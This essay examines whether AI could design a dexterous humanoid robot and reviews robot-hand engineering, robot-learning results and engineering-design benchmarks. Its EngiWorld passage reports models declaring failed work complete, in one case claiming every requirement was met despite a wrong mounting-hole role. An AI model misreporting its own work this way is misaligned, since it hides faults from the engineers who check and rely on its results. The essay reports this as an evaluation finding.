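An AI would have to design the robot's body and also supply the software that controls it, and it could succeed at one and fail at the other. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026, a robot hand called OmniHand won events that included connecting cables, opening bottles and fixing nails. The hand was good enough for this work, but according to MANUS's *Gold Medals at the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games*, a person was controlling it in real time with MANUS's sensor gloves.

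In the engineering test, "design" most naturally refers to the robot's body, meaning its motors, joints, sensors, battery and frame. But whether the finished robot is "dextrous" also depends on how it is controlled. An AI might design an excellent hand and leave people to program it, or skilfully operate a robot that people designed. Brooks's two test cases for AGI differ in a similar way, since his care robot has to act in a real home and his hospital planner only has to produce a plan.

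Since the test ends with a working robot, it makes most sense to require the AI to design both the body and the control system. AI has made much more progress on control than on body design.

### Why hands are hard

A mechanism's degrees of freedom are the independent ways it can move. An elbow that only bends and straightens has one. A common count for the human hand, excluding the wrist, is 21, with four for each finger and five for the thumb. Tesla's Optimus hand has 22, so robots can already match the human number. The roboticist Benjie Holson notes in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* (2025) that Tesla moves the fingers with cables because the motors don't fit inside a hand.

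A rough calculation shows why the motors don't fit in the fingers. Suppose a fingertip 8 cm from the knuckle must press with 20 newtons, enough to hold up 2 kg. The knuckle needs a torque (turning force) of 20 × 0.08 = 1.6 newton-metres. If a motor small enough for a finger produces 0.001 newton-metres, it needs gears that multiply its torque by 1,600 and divide its speed by the same factor. Even at 30,000 revolutions a minute, the motor would take 0.8 seconds to bend the finger through a right angle.

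Such gearing also makes gentle contact difficult. It multiplies the motor's inertia at the knuckle by 2.56 million, the square of the gear ratio, so the finger barely gives way when it meets an egg.

A motor in the forearm can be much bigger. With 50 times the torque, it would need a gear ratio of only 32, but it would have to pull the finger with a cable that runs past the wrist, and cables stretch. In 2008 Holson worked on a robot with one hand that had 22 degrees of freedom, and he found it extremely hard to control the fingers and keep the cables at the right tension. For most remote-controlled tasks he ended up using the robot's other hand, a big gripper with two fingers.

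Hands also need a sense of touch, and no robot hand has one close to a human's. Brooks's *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) cites an estimate of about 17,000 touch receptors in the hairless skin of a human hand, with about 1,000 at each fingertip. It also describes an experiment in which a woman took seven seconds to pick a match from a box and light it. When her fingertips were anaesthetised, she took four times as long, although she could still feel the rest of her hand and the forces in her muscles.

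The parts must also last. A hand that packs 165 items an hour for 16 hours a day will close at least 790,000 times in 300 days, wearing its joints and cables a little each time. Brooks says nobody has made jointed fingers that are strong and durable enough for industrial use. Most robot hands still consist of two parallel jaws, a design from the mid-1960s.

The rest of the body has to carry whatever the designer chooses. A robot that used 500 watts throughout an eight-hour shift would need 4 kilowatt-hours, or about 20 kg of batteries at 200 watt-hours per kilogram. Heavier batteries need stronger legs, which use more power. Mass production may not reduce the cost as much as people hope. Brooks, quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2025), thinks robot bodies might be four times as large as they need to be, which leaves room for perhaps a fourfold fall in price. Computer chips became cheaper by far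 more than that because engineers could keep shrinking them, but a robot has to stay large and strong enough to lift the same loads.

### How robots learn to use their hands

Robots now learn most hand skills from demonstration. A person remotely guides the robot through a short task hundreds of times, and a neural network learns to imitate the recordings. This takes a lot of labour. DonanımHaber's *OpenAI sessizce robot eğitimi gerçekleştiriyor* describes an OpenAI laboratory, set up in February 2025, where about 100 people produced training data by remotely operating robot arms. The tasks included folding laundry and putting bread in a toaster.

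A vision-language-action model, or VLA, lets a robot use what a model has already learned from text and images, such as what a teapot is. Further training teaches the model to output movements instead of words. According to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, Google researchers built the first VLA in 2023 by training on 130,000 robot demonstrations. Its largest version could give the robot only one to three commands a second. Physical Intelligence's π0, a later and much smaller model, needs 73 milliseconds to plan the next second of movement. It could change its plan six times in the roughly 0.45 seconds an egg takes to fall one metre.

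Imitation alone limits a robot to roughly the skill of the person who operated it. Reinforcement learning can take the robot further because it also learns from its own practice. In November 2025, Physical Intelligence published a method that uses such practice to make its models faster and more reliable on real tasks. Practice in simulation costs less because a simulated robot can fall repeatedly without damaging hardware. Simulation works better for walking than for handling cloth or food, which are hard to simulate accurately.

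### Brooks's argument and Holson's chores

Brooks doubts that this kind of training will make today's humanoids dextrous. He points out that machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text only after engineers had found good ways to record and prepare each kind of data. Speech recognition, for example, benefited from decades of telephone research that had established which parts of a sound a listener needs. No such tradition exists for touch, which people can't yet record, store and replay in any detail. Figure, a Californian maker of humanoids, and Tesla were planning to train their robots mainly on video of people at work, which doesn't capture touch.

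Brooks also thinks most laboratories are teaching robots the wrong thing. They train networks to map what the robot senses directly to its next action, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. He concludes that the first profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years away. He has a commercial interest in the question, because his company, Robust.AI, builds wheeled warehouse robots.

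To show how much humanoids would have to do, Brooks cited 15 chores that Holson, his colleague at Robust.AI, had published that same month as the Humanoid Olympic Games:

| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Push door with a round knob | Self-closing push door | Self-closing pull door |
| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt | Turn a sock inside out | Hang up a dress shirt |
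| Tools | Clean a window | Make a peanut butter sandwich | Use a key |
| Fingertips | Roll up matched socks | Use a dog-waste bag | Peel an orange |
| Wet jobs | Wipe a counter | Wash peanut butter off its own hand | Clean a greasy pan |

The robot had to work autonomously, in an uncut video at normal speed, and could take up to ten times as long as Holson did. It didn't need legs. Holson chose tasks that he thought would need new techniques, such as force sensing or hands with many fingers, and he expected the hardest to take a year or more to solve.

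Robots completed most of the 15 tasks within three months. A robot from IHMC Robotics got through the door with the round knob by mid-October 2025. In December, Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) showed a robot doing ten of the tasks, including the gold-medal door, key and pan tasks. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* credits the company with 11, probably because it includes peeling an orange, which the robot did with a metal tool, against the rules.

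These robots weren't humanoids. They had simple grippers instead of fingered hands, and for some tasks the company used a robot that couldn't move around the room. One gold medal was out of reach because the gripper was too wide to go into a shirt sleeve, and no improvement in control could have fixed that without a change to the hand.

The robots also succeeded only 52% of the time on average, after less than nine hours of new training data for most tasks. A household robot that had to do ten such chores in a row, each with an independent 52% chance of success, would finish the whole list about once in 690 tries. To finish the list 90% of the time, it would need a success rate of about 99% on each chore.

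Still, the result is strong evidence that these chores don't require touch, because the robots had no force sensors. Holson told Scientific American that a camera close to the fingers can show their rubber bending, or a knife pressing into the bread, and the model can infer the force from that. In Robots and Startups' *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*, he admits he was wrong about force feedback, many-fingered hands and waterproofing.

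Brooks may still be right about humanoids at work. His forecast was about profitable use, and a robot that fails half the time is unlikely to be profitable. Holson says that a different table, different lighting or a different sock might make the Physical Intelligence robots fail, and that each step toward handling such changes seems to need about ten times as much data. He now thinks home robots are at least six years away, down from his earlier estimate of at least 15.

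Holson has since published a harder list in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics: Part II*. Its tasks include catching a thrown egg, hammering in a nail, sorting a hand of playing cards and putting a cover on a duvet. Several of the tasks need speed, and sorting cards and using a yo-yo seem to need a more human-like hand. He compares current robots to a three-year-old with the patience of a computer.

Karol Hausman and Tobi Springenberg of Physical Intelligence argue in Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task* that a lack of intelligence, rather than inadequate hardware, has held robotics back. Their company sells robot intelligence, so they have a commercial interest in this view, but OmniHand's medals support it for some tasks. If a robot can open a bottle when a person controls it remotely, its body isn't what stops it from opening the bottle on its own. Tasks that a remote operator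 can't do either, such as getting a wide gripper into a sleeve, require a better body.

### General models take the controls

Until mid-2026, general language models were poor at directly moving a robot. Understanding Robots reports that the best one Anthropic tested in July, Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded at 5.5% of a standard set of tasks with a simulated arm. A specialised vision-language-action model (VLA) scored 86%. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. On one of the independent evaluator Robocurve's tasks, putting a block in a bowl, Astra succeeded 95% of the time, up from 5% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

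Nvidia tested Astra on simulated handling tasks without giving it any special robot training. unwire.hk's *OpenAI 解散機械人團隊 GPT-6 Astra 模擬成功率 74.8% 勝專用模型 51%* (2026) reports that Astra succeeded 74.8% of the time, compared with 51.0% for the best specialised model on the public leaderboard. Nvidia didn't run the specialised model itself, so the comparison isn't perfect. Each success cost about $36 in computing, so loading 30 dishes would cost almost $1,100. A simpler way of using Astra succeeded 66.3% of the time for about $2 per success, but the model needed almost 19 seconds for each decision, about 40 times as long as the egg takes to fall.

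In November, OpenAI dissolved its separate robotics team and moved its researchers into the main research group, saying that general models now work for robots. Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, said OpenAI apparently no longer sees robotics as a special problem, according to Infobae's *OpenAI disolvió su equipo de robótica* (2026). Shi still expects robots to carry small specialised models, since a large one runs on distant servers and reacts slowly. OpenAI was also trying to cut costs, which may have influenced the decision. The company is developing its own humanoid. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, hopes to show it in 2027, according to Ryan's *OpenAI Dismantles Standalone Robotics Team as it Bets on Bigger AI Models*.

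The best evidence about general models and humanoids comes from a benchmark that the testing company Artificial Analysis released on 25 November. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, by Laurente-Ticong, describes how nine models wrote code to run a simulated Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands, while separate software kept the robot balanced. The winner, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 61 of 100 attempts across ten kinds of task. It could play a toy piano, and all nine models steered the robot perfectly through a warehouse.

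Fingers are of little use to a robot that can't control them, and the models were terrible at picking things up. None of them got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they put only five dishes in the rack. Whenever a model got a box onto a shelf, the robot had squeezed the box between its palms rather than closing its fingers around it.

Some of this weakness comes from the software that connects the model to the robot. Laurente-Ticong also reports a Robocurve experiment in which Astra used real robot arms to stand up three bottles. New controls let it send several commands at once and adjust the speed, and its successes rose from five out of ten to ten out of ten, while the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to four. The model and the arms stayed the same, so an AI that designs a robot would have to design this software well too.

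### Demonstrations and paid work

Humanoids can now perform impressive feats. In April 2026 a humanoid ran a half-marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, faster than the human record. Scientific American's *A robot ran a half marathon faster than a human* (2026) points out that the robot had a map of the course in advance and a crew of handlers. Brooks warned afterwards in Scientific American that people see a robot do one thing well and wrongly assume it has a human's general competence.

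Figure's demonstration of its Helix 02 software in January 2026 was closer to useful work. The company says its humanoid moved around a room for four minutes and carried out 61 actions without help, using touch sensors and cameras in its palms. But we can't tell from a single run how many others failed. According to TechRadar's *Unitree CEO says robotics breakthrough could happen in 2027*, a Unitree robot under Astra's control tidied a kitchen at Stanford University that it had never seen. This is stronger evidence of generality because nobody had trained the robot for that room.

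Unitree's chief executive, Wang Xingxing, suggests a better threshold: a robot should complete 80% of its tasks in 80% of unfamiliar places when someone simply tells it what to do. In August he thought such a breakthrough could take ten years, but after Astra he said one or two. He sells robots, so optimistic forecasts also help his business. Jonathan Roberts, a robotics professor in Australia, wrote in August that a humanoid that could make tea in your own kitchen was still science fiction.

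Measured commercial results mostly come from robots that aren't humanoids. Robohorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports that one robot at a laundry worked without human help 92% of the time, and another packed 165 items an hour in a warehouse. Among humanoid makers, the company Figure reported in late 2025 that its previous model had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW plant in about 1,250 hours. That was one repeated job, and the numbers are the company's own.

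Other companies were still preparing. In early 2026 Tesla said a production-ready Optimus was coming soon, and it planned to convert part of its Fremont car factory to build the robot. The head of Boston Dynamics said its humanoid, Atlas, would start by sorting parts for assembly and that humanoids might enter homes in five to ten years. China makes most of the world's humanoids, according to Fortune (2026), and in July the United States banned imports of new foreign-made models.

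### AI that designs the body

People designed the bodies of all the humanoids in these tests and factories. Computers have designed robot bodies for decades, but only simple ones. In 2000 Hod Lipson and Jordan Pollack used a program to evolve simulated robots made of bars and motors, keeping the ones that moved furthest. They 3D-printed some of these and fitted the motors by hand, and the robots crawled.

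Newer methods are much faster. In 2023 Sam Kriegman of Northwestern University and his colleagues used a program to turn a simulated block of soft material into something that could walk. The program calculated how each small change in shape would affect the robot's movement, and in 26 seconds on a laptop it produced a three-legged body. The researchers cast it in silicone and made it walk by pumping air in and out. The robot had no hands, sensors or battery, so the program avoided nearly all the trade-offs that make a humanoid difficult to design.

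Language models can also help decide what to build and how. In 2023, Francesco Stella, Cosimo Della Santina and Josie Hughes asked ChatGPT what kind of robot would be useful in farming and how to build it. ChatGPT suggested the crop, the general shape and suitable materials, and the researchers chose among its suggestions and built a working gripper for picking tomatoes. A current model could probably do much more of the technical drawing.

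An AI free to choose the robot's shape might not propose a humanoid. Holson prefers arms on a wheeled base, because a humanoid that loses power falls over, and keeping one upright takes fast, forceful movements that could hurt someone nearby. An executive at FedEx wants a robot with extra elbows for unloading trucks. Requiring a human shape therefore makes the design problem harder than it needs to be for most of the chores.

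If the customer does insist, the AI has to choose the motors, gears, cables, sensors and batteries together. Researchers have used computer searches to improve the shape and arrangement of robot fingers, but people had usually already chosen the parts and goals. There seems to be no public example of an AI producing a full design package for a humanoid.

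## How well do AI systems do on engineering design tasks that can be scored today?

The best current models score about 50% on the most realistic set of tasks. Han, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *PLE*, gave AI systems 85 jobs that an engineering firm might bill to a client, such as sizing the electrical cables for a building. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 50.6%, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 48.3% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 43.2%. Claude averaged about an hour per job, and nobody built anything from the results.

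An AI that gets half marks might have designed half of its cables perfectly or made every cable slightly unsafe. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how the benchmark awards marks.

### One task from prompt to score

One task in EngDesign, the 2025 benchmark by Guo and colleagues, is to control the temperature of a stirred tank. In an example with invented numbers, the tank gets 63% of the way to a new temperature in 10 minutes without a controller. The task is to design a controller that brings the tank within 2% of a new target in the same time without overshooting.

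The AI has to give its reasoning and its final settings in separate parts of its answer. If it chooses a standard type of controller with a gain of 4, the tank responds four times as fast. The remaining error then shrinks as e^(−t/2.5), where t is in minutes, and reaches 2% after 2.5 × ln(50) = 9.8 minutes.

A program extracts the settings from the answer, runs them in a simulator and measures how the tank behaves. It returns a pass or fail, a score out of 100 and a log. A design with a gain of 4 passes. One with a gain of 3 fails because the tank needs 13 minutes, though it could still earn some points for being stable.

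Guo and colleagues gave the 101 tasks to 12 models from 2024 and early 2025, with three tries at each task. OpenAI's o3 did best, passing 34% of its attempts, while the older GPT-4o passed 16%. In robotics, o3 passed 63% of its attempts, but no model passed any of the five tasks on analog chips. Nobody seems to have published results on the full set for the models of late 2026, so these scores mainly show how earlier models did.

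The models were also inconsistent. The most consistent was o1, another OpenAI model, which passed all three tries on only 62% of the tasks it passed at least once. An engineering firm using it would have needed a way to tell good tries from bad ones.

### Why the designs fail

Guo and colleagues sorted the failures of three models by hand. Between 55% and 67% came from missing engineering knowledge or from breaking a limit stated in the prompt. Another 10% to 19% came from applying a memorised or textbook solution without adapting it to the task. Calculation errors made up at most 9%.

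Newer models still make this last mistake. Theodoros Galanos leads an AI team at Aurecon, a consultancy that designs bridges, tunnels and airports. In his June 2026 talk *Your AI Can't Engineer (Yet)*, available on Conffab, he presented ACBench, a benchmark for this kind of work. In one example, a calculation for a shallow foundation, xAI's Grok 4.3 had every number it needed but used a textbook formula instead of the project's own table, and its answer was off by about 20%.

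In another example, Galanos deliberately left out a walking speed that the calculation needed. The model didn't point out the omission and confidently gave a different answer in each of three trials. A human engineer would probably have asked for the number. This is a serious weakness for the engineering test, because anyone who requests a fusion plant will leave out many of the numbers needed to design it.

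ACBench has 552 tasks, made by varying the details of 184 templates from five disciplines. Galanos ran them on 15 models. One task asks whether the devices on a fire alarm circuit will overload its power supply. A checker marks each part of the answer separately, and a model that got two of four parts wrong scored about 50%. That score is useful for comparing models, but nobody would install a fire alarm based on an answer that was half wrong.

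No model got a perfect score, even though Galanos describes the tasks as very simple. He acknowledges that the trial left out some leading models. He also reports finding bugs in his own checkers, so a low score can result from an error in the benchmark.

Another common failure is to hand in faulty work as finished. *EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on tasks in 26 professional programs for jobs such as drawing parts, simulating them and laying out circuit boards. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 came first with 44.7 out of 100, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with 38.6. Both companies have since released stronger models. Claude Opus 5 had declared the work complete in 74% of its failures, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 87%.

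In one of these runs, the model gave a mounting hole a role that didn't match the circuit board, then reported that it had met every requirement. Mistakes like this create extra checking because they are easy to miss. Engineers would have to check a whole rocket if an AI wrongly claimed to have finished it, but they would know where to look if the AI admitted that it couldn't finish the fuel pump.

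### What more attempts achieve

Guo and colleagues also showed four of the models their results and had them try again. On a subset of 71 tasks, o3's pass rate rose to almost 60% after ten rounds. Still, none of the models they tried solved the analog chip tasks.

The models in that experiment, like Simonds's small model for designing rockets, saw results from the same program that scored them. This makes the task easier than one where the simulator and the real test can give different results.

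*Frontier-Eng* (Chi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 47 tasks, each of which gives the AI a working but usually crude design and 100 attempts to improve it. The tasks include charging a battery quickly without damaging it and making a tower lighter without letting it bend too far. For each attempt, a checker that the AI can't alter first tests whether the design is allowed and then scores it.

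In one task the AI runs a simulated data centre. It can delay computing jobs, adjust the cooling and charge or drain a battery. The checker compares the result with a policy that does almost nothing:

Score = 100 × √(0.85C + 0.15W) − 5D − 0.5L

Here C and W are the fractions by which the AI cuts carbon emissions and water use, D is the number of jobs it drops and L is the number it finishes late. The final score is the average over four simulated eight-day periods, and no period can score below zero.

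If the AI cuts both carbon and water by 10%, it scores 31.6. Cutting both by 20% raises the score to only 44.7, because the formula takes a square root, so each further saving adds less. If the AI gets that second 10% by dropping two jobs and finishing four late, it loses 12 points and scores 32.7, about one point more than for the 10% cut. People had to decide in advance how much a dropped job matters compared with a tonne of carbon.

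Scores on such different tasks can't be added up, so Chi and colleagues rank the models on each task and average the ranks. GPT-5.4 came first of nine models with an average rank of 3.54, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 with 3.63. But this result came from GPT-5.4's second run, which replaced a first run where its average rank was 5.68. If repeating the test can change a model's average rank that much, a lead of 0.09 doesn't show that GPT-5.4 is better than Claude Opus 4.6.

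GPT-5.4 came first or joint first on 24 of the 47 tasks, including both on battery charging, but last on all three about structures. A rocket needs good structures as well as good batteries, so an AI with these strengths and weaknesses would have trouble with the whole vehicle even if its average rank were excellent.

Chi and colleagues also gave one model 500 attempts at each task and found sharply diminishing returns. The chance that an attempt improved on the best design so far fell roughly as 1/t, where t is the attempt number. At that rate, attempts 100 to 1,000 produce only about as many improvements as attempts 10 to 100. The improvements also get smaller. More computation therefore helps less and less, at least when the AI keeps working in the same way.

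Han and colleagues consider Frontier-Eng close to saturation because the best AI system improves on the starting design in 97.9% of the tasks. This isn't a very good reason, because an AI can improve on a starting design and still be far from the best possible one. In the data centre task, for example, the starting policy delays no jobs and never uses the battery.

### Whole jobs

PLE is closer to engineers' daily work. Each task comes with a project folder of 61 files on average, some of them out of date. The AI has to work out which files apply, then produce the reports, spreadsheets or drawings the client asked for.

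In one task, the AI gets a 3D model of a hall containing 128 equipment cabinets and has to route power lines, cable trays, cooling pipes and fire sprinklers through the space under the ceiling. The routes should be short, and the score is zero if any two things collide or a row of cabinets doesn't get its connections.

Most of the design tasks have a more forgiving formula:

Score = 0.4p + 0.6 × G × V

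Here p is the fraction of all requirements that the design meets. G is 1 if the design meets every hard requirement (those about safety and feasibility) and 0 otherwise. V measures how good the design is, from 0 for a plain design that only follows the rules to 1 for the best theoretically possible.

Suppose the plain design costs $150,000 and no design that follows the rules can cost less than $100,000. A $120,000 design that follows every rule gets a V of 0.5 and scores 70%. A design that breaks one safety rule out of 20 requirements scores 38%, whatever it costs. The plain design scores 40%, so a safe design that saves no money scores nearly the same as an unsafe one.

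On these tasks, Claude Opus 5.5's designs met 91% of their requirements on average, but only 41% of the designs met every hard requirement, so more than half were unsafe or unworkable in at least one respect. Meeting 91% of the requirements is worth about 36 points under the formula, so roughly three quarters of Claude's 48% on this half of the benchmark came from meeting most of the requirements, and very little came from designing well.

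The scores may also make AI look worse than it is. An AI system built 41 of the 85 tasks, each from an engineer's brief, and kept making each one harder until Claude Opus 5 could no longer do it well. A benchmark made this way will show that leading models struggle, whatever their general level. Han and colleagues also report no scores for human engineers, so we don't know whether a good engineer with the same folder and six hours would get 95% or 60%.

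The order of the top two models is also uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5 judged every model's written work, including its own. When Gemini judged instead, Gemini's marks rose by 2.3 points more than Claude's did. Claude's lead over Astra is the same size, 2.3 points, though that lead is on the whole benchmark rather than only the written work.

The upward trend in scores is clearer than the ranking of the models. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was already available when Frontier-Eng appeared in April 2026, scores 14% on PLE. Gemini 4 Argon, announced at the end of September, scores three times as high. Today's scores are therefore a poor basis for concluding that AI will be unable to do this work in two years.

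AI does much worse when a job has to pass through several programs. In EngiWorld, only 6 of 168 attempts at such tasks succeeded. In one failed run, a drawing lost its scale between programs. In another, a table column had the wrong name, so the next program couldn't use the table.

These failures had more to do with moving files than with engineering. Gao and colleagues repeated four of the tasks but let the AI choose its own software and method. The models succeeded in 13 of 28 attempts, after failing all 28 at the original versions. An AI that can pick its own tools is therefore considerably more capable than the headline figure suggests. Human engineers don't always have that choice, because their suppliers and colleagues already use particular programs.

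Manufacturing is a more worrying weakness. No model scored above 12.5 out of 100 on the 16 EngiWorld tasks that involve preparing a part for the machines that will make it. An AI must be able to do this to finish a design package, even if its drawings are good.

### Six levels of engineering ability

P-1 AI's framework offers a way to compare these tasks with the four feats. Neema and colleagues adapted it from Bloom's taxonomy, a scheme that teachers use to rank learning goals from recalling facts to making judgements. They illustrate each level with questions about drones:

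| Level | Example | How to mark it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Remember | Give the equation for a propeller's thrust | Look up the answer |
| 2. Understand | Find the propeller's dimensions in a given design | Look up the answer |
| 3. Apply | Work out the thrust of a larger propeller | Calculate it |
| 4. Analyse | Explain why a 12 kg drone can't take off | Apply the proposed fix in a simulator |
| 5. Create | Design a drone that carries 6 kg and hovers for 12 minutes | Check the limits, simulate, compare with known designs |
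| 6. Reflect | Explain which of your own assumptions made a drone climb badly at high altitude | Mostly human judges |

At level 3, thrust grows with the fourth power of the propeller's diameter if the speed stays the same, so increasing the diameter from 18 to 20 inches multiplies thrust by (20/18)^4 = 1.52. A computer can check this calculation instantly.

Level 5 is much harder to mark, as the framework's own example shows. The expected answer specifies a 12 amp-hour battery and four motors that each draw 19 to 21 amps. Together the motors would draw at least 76 amps and empty the battery in about nine and a half minutes, not the 12 to 14 minutes given in the answer. If those currents are for hovering, as the stated thrust implies, the expected answer fails the task's requirement. A marker who compared an AI's design with this answer could take points off for choosing a large enough battery.

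The framework is less useful for marking drawings. Neema and colleagues say that real answers would be CAD models or models in SysML, a language for describing how the parts of a system fit together. Engineering software would first check that the file is valid and then whether the design makes sense, but they leave the details for later. EngiWorld now does part of this checking by reopening the AI's files and measuring the shapes inside. P-1 AI doesn't seem to have published any model's scores on its framework.

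EngDesign, Frontier-Eng and PLE mostly test level 5, with the goals and rules already written down. The four feats also need level 6. If a fusion plant keeps breaking down, its engineers need to work out which of their own assumptions was wrong, and none of these benchmarks measures that ability.

### How far the benchmarks are from the four feats

| | Who sets the requirements | Length of one task | What has to work together | Does anyone build it? |
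|---|---|---|---|---|
| EngDesign | The prompt | One answer, or ten rounds | Usually one device or program | No |
| Frontier-Eng | The prompt and a fixed formula | 100 attempts in a simulator | Up to a few systems | No |
| ACBench | A template | A short calculation | Usually one part | No |
| EngiWorld | A written brief, sometimes with drawings | Up to five hours | Sometimes several programs | No |
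| PLE | A client's brief, plus rules hidden in the files | About an hour for the best model | A few building systems | No |
| The four feats | A customer names the goal and the AI works out the rest | Probably years | Thousands of parts, except for the superconductor | Yes |

Designing a rocket takes far longer than the engineering tasks that can be scored today. If a team of 100 engineers needed five years, that would be about a million hours of work. An hour of an AI's time may replace several days of a person's, but the rocket design would still take many thousands of times longer than the scored tasks. Errors in such a long project also have much more time to spread before anyone notices them.

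The difference in who sets the requirements may matter even more. A benchmark can only penalize faults that its writers anticipated. A typical checker would have no rule against the traces of chlorine that helped crack the cooling pipes at ITER. *Vibe Building* (2026), whose benchmark checks building structures against design codes, warns that a pass certifies compliance with particular clauses of the codes, not that the building is safe.

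### What a high score would predict

An AI that scored 95% on PLE could probably take over much of the routine work of engineers who design building services, with a licensed engineer checking the results. That would be worth a lot of money. Such a score would also be good evidence that the AI could do similar work in a larger project, such as routing the cooling pipes in a fusion plant.

Such a score would predict rather little about the four feats as wholes, though more about some than others. It would be most useful for the reusable rocket, where people already know roughly what the parts must do and software can simulate many of them. It would predict less about the humanoid robot, because none of these benchmarks requires designing a hand together with the software that controls it. It would predict almost nothing about the superconductor, because every task in PLE relies on known physics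 and published rules, and an AI could be superb at those tasks without having any idea which material superconducts at room temperature.

Low scores need just as much care, because they can reflect trouble using the software rather than a lack of engineering knowledge. With the same knowledge, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 48 on the EngiWorld tasks where it could type commands and only 2 on those where it had to use a mouse and look at the screen.

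The most useful number to watch is probably the share of PLE designs that meet every hard requirement, rather than the overall score, because a single unsafe part can destroy a rocket however good the others are. The best model's share is 41%. If that rose to 99% on tasks that took weeks instead of an hour, it would be reasonable to start asking AI systems to design whole engines.

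## Would success at such a feat show general intelligence?

Success would be good evidence of general intelligence if one system did the whole job with little human help, but it wouldn't be proof. The strength of the evidence depends mainly on whether a specialised system could have done the same thing.

The argument that success would be enough to show general intelligence rests on the range of abilities a complete design requires. A rocket designer needs physics from several fields, has to balance weight against strength and cost, and has to plan years of work in a sensible order. The designer must also decide which test results to believe and find the cause when a part fails. According to this argument, only general intelligence could handle all of these tasks, even if a narrow technique might handle any one of them.

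Some of these requirements are much better evidence of generality than others. Knowing the physics shows little, because people can build it into software, as LEAP 71 did with Noyron. Making trade-offs also shows little once someone has specified the criteria, because an optimisation program can then try a million tank thicknesses with no understanding of tanks. Planning is somewhat better evidence, because circumstances can change during a rocket project, which may lose its only valve supplier. Chess programs also plan many moves ahead, but under fixed rules.

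Judging evidence is harder to reduce to a fixed procedure. The two hobby rockets whose heights Pak and colleagues measured flew 19% and 16% lower than predicted. A good engineer would notice that both fell short and suspect a shared cause, such as more air resistance than the simulator assumed or altimeters that read low. She would then look for a simple test to distinguish between these causes. Nobody can write all such reasoning into a program in advance, because nobody can foresee every surprise.

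Recovery from error is good evidence for the same reason. An AI that builds a working rocket on its fourth attempt, after correctly diagnosing three failures, may give us more reason to think it is generally intelligent than one that succeeds the first time. An AI that succeeds the first time might have worked from memory or from rules that people gave it.

### The lesson of chess

People once made almost the same argument about chess. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) quotes the psychologist and computer scientist Allen Newell, who wrote in 1973 that chess involves reasoning, search, planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning. Many people assumed that a machine would need all these abilities to play well. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, using a method based on searching through possible moves. The method was useless for anything except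 chess and perhaps similar board games.

Newell was right about humans. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have learned it, using an ability that could also have taught them many other things. But a machine can reach the same skill without that general ability. A more recent example is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which does Nobel-winning work predicting protein structures but can't help with an unrelated problem such as a leaking fuel pump. Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* attributes AlphaFold's strength to narrow, specialised data that scientists collected over decades.

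Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, rather than as its skill at a task. By this definition, a system is more intelligent if it reaches the same skill with less built-in knowledge and less practice, on tasks less like what it has seen before.

Developers can give a system skill without this kind of intelligence by building in knowledge of the task, as with Deep Blue, or by supplying enormous amounts of practice. OpenAI Five, a system for the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. Within days of its release to the public, players who weren't champions found strategies that reliably beat it. It could also play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of more than 100 characters.

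Suppose two AI systems design equally good landing legs for a rocket. One practised on a million simulated legs, while the other read general engineering textbooks and made ten attempts. By Chollet's definition, the second system is much more intelligent, but a drop test of the legs would not reveal this. To judge whether the feat shows intelligence, we would also have to know what training and prior knowledge the system had.

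Chollet concludes that skill at a task never demonstrates intelligence unless the task consists of acquiring skills across a broad range. Taken strictly, this means that building a single rocket could never be enough to show intelligence. But a long engineering project is closer to Chollet's exception than chess is, because the designers have to learn things that nobody knew at the start. An AI that worked out from its own experiments how tritium gets stuck in a fusion plant's pipes would have acquired new knowledge during the project. The more of the project that consists of such learning, the less the AI's success resembles Deep Blue's success at chess.

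Chollet's definition is also controversial. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) describes it as a step forward but questions whether intelligence reduces to efficient learning. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that definitions based on performance may be so loose that existing systems pass, whereas Chollet's approach may be so narrow that it measures only aptitude for the abstract puzzles in his own benchmark, ARC.

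The objection from specialised systems doesn't depend on Chollet being right. Even if you define AGI purely by performance, it has to perform well across many kinds of task, and building a rocket is only one. But unlike in 2019, the leading AI models are no longer confined to one game, so if a language model designs a rocket, we can test it on other tasks too.

### Which feats a specialised search could achieve

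Of the four feats, the superconductor is the most likely to be achieved by a specialised search program. The answer could be one material and a recipe for it, and the main measure of success is one number, the critical temperature, which suits a program that generates millions of candidates and ranks them. CALYPSO, which has no general abilities, helped to predict the hydride of lanthanum and scandium before anyone made it. If a similar program found a material that superconducts at room temperature and ambient pressure, the discovery would be valuable, but it would be almost no evidence that the program was an AGI.

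The reusable rocket is probably next, because people can write down many of the rules for designing its parts. For the fusion plant and the humanoid robot, specialised software might design large pieces, such as a plasma shape or a set of finger joints, but someone or something still has to make the pieces work together. When people do this, they supply the generality. But if a program does it for thousands of parts, including parts its makers never considered, it starts to seem odd to call that program narrow.

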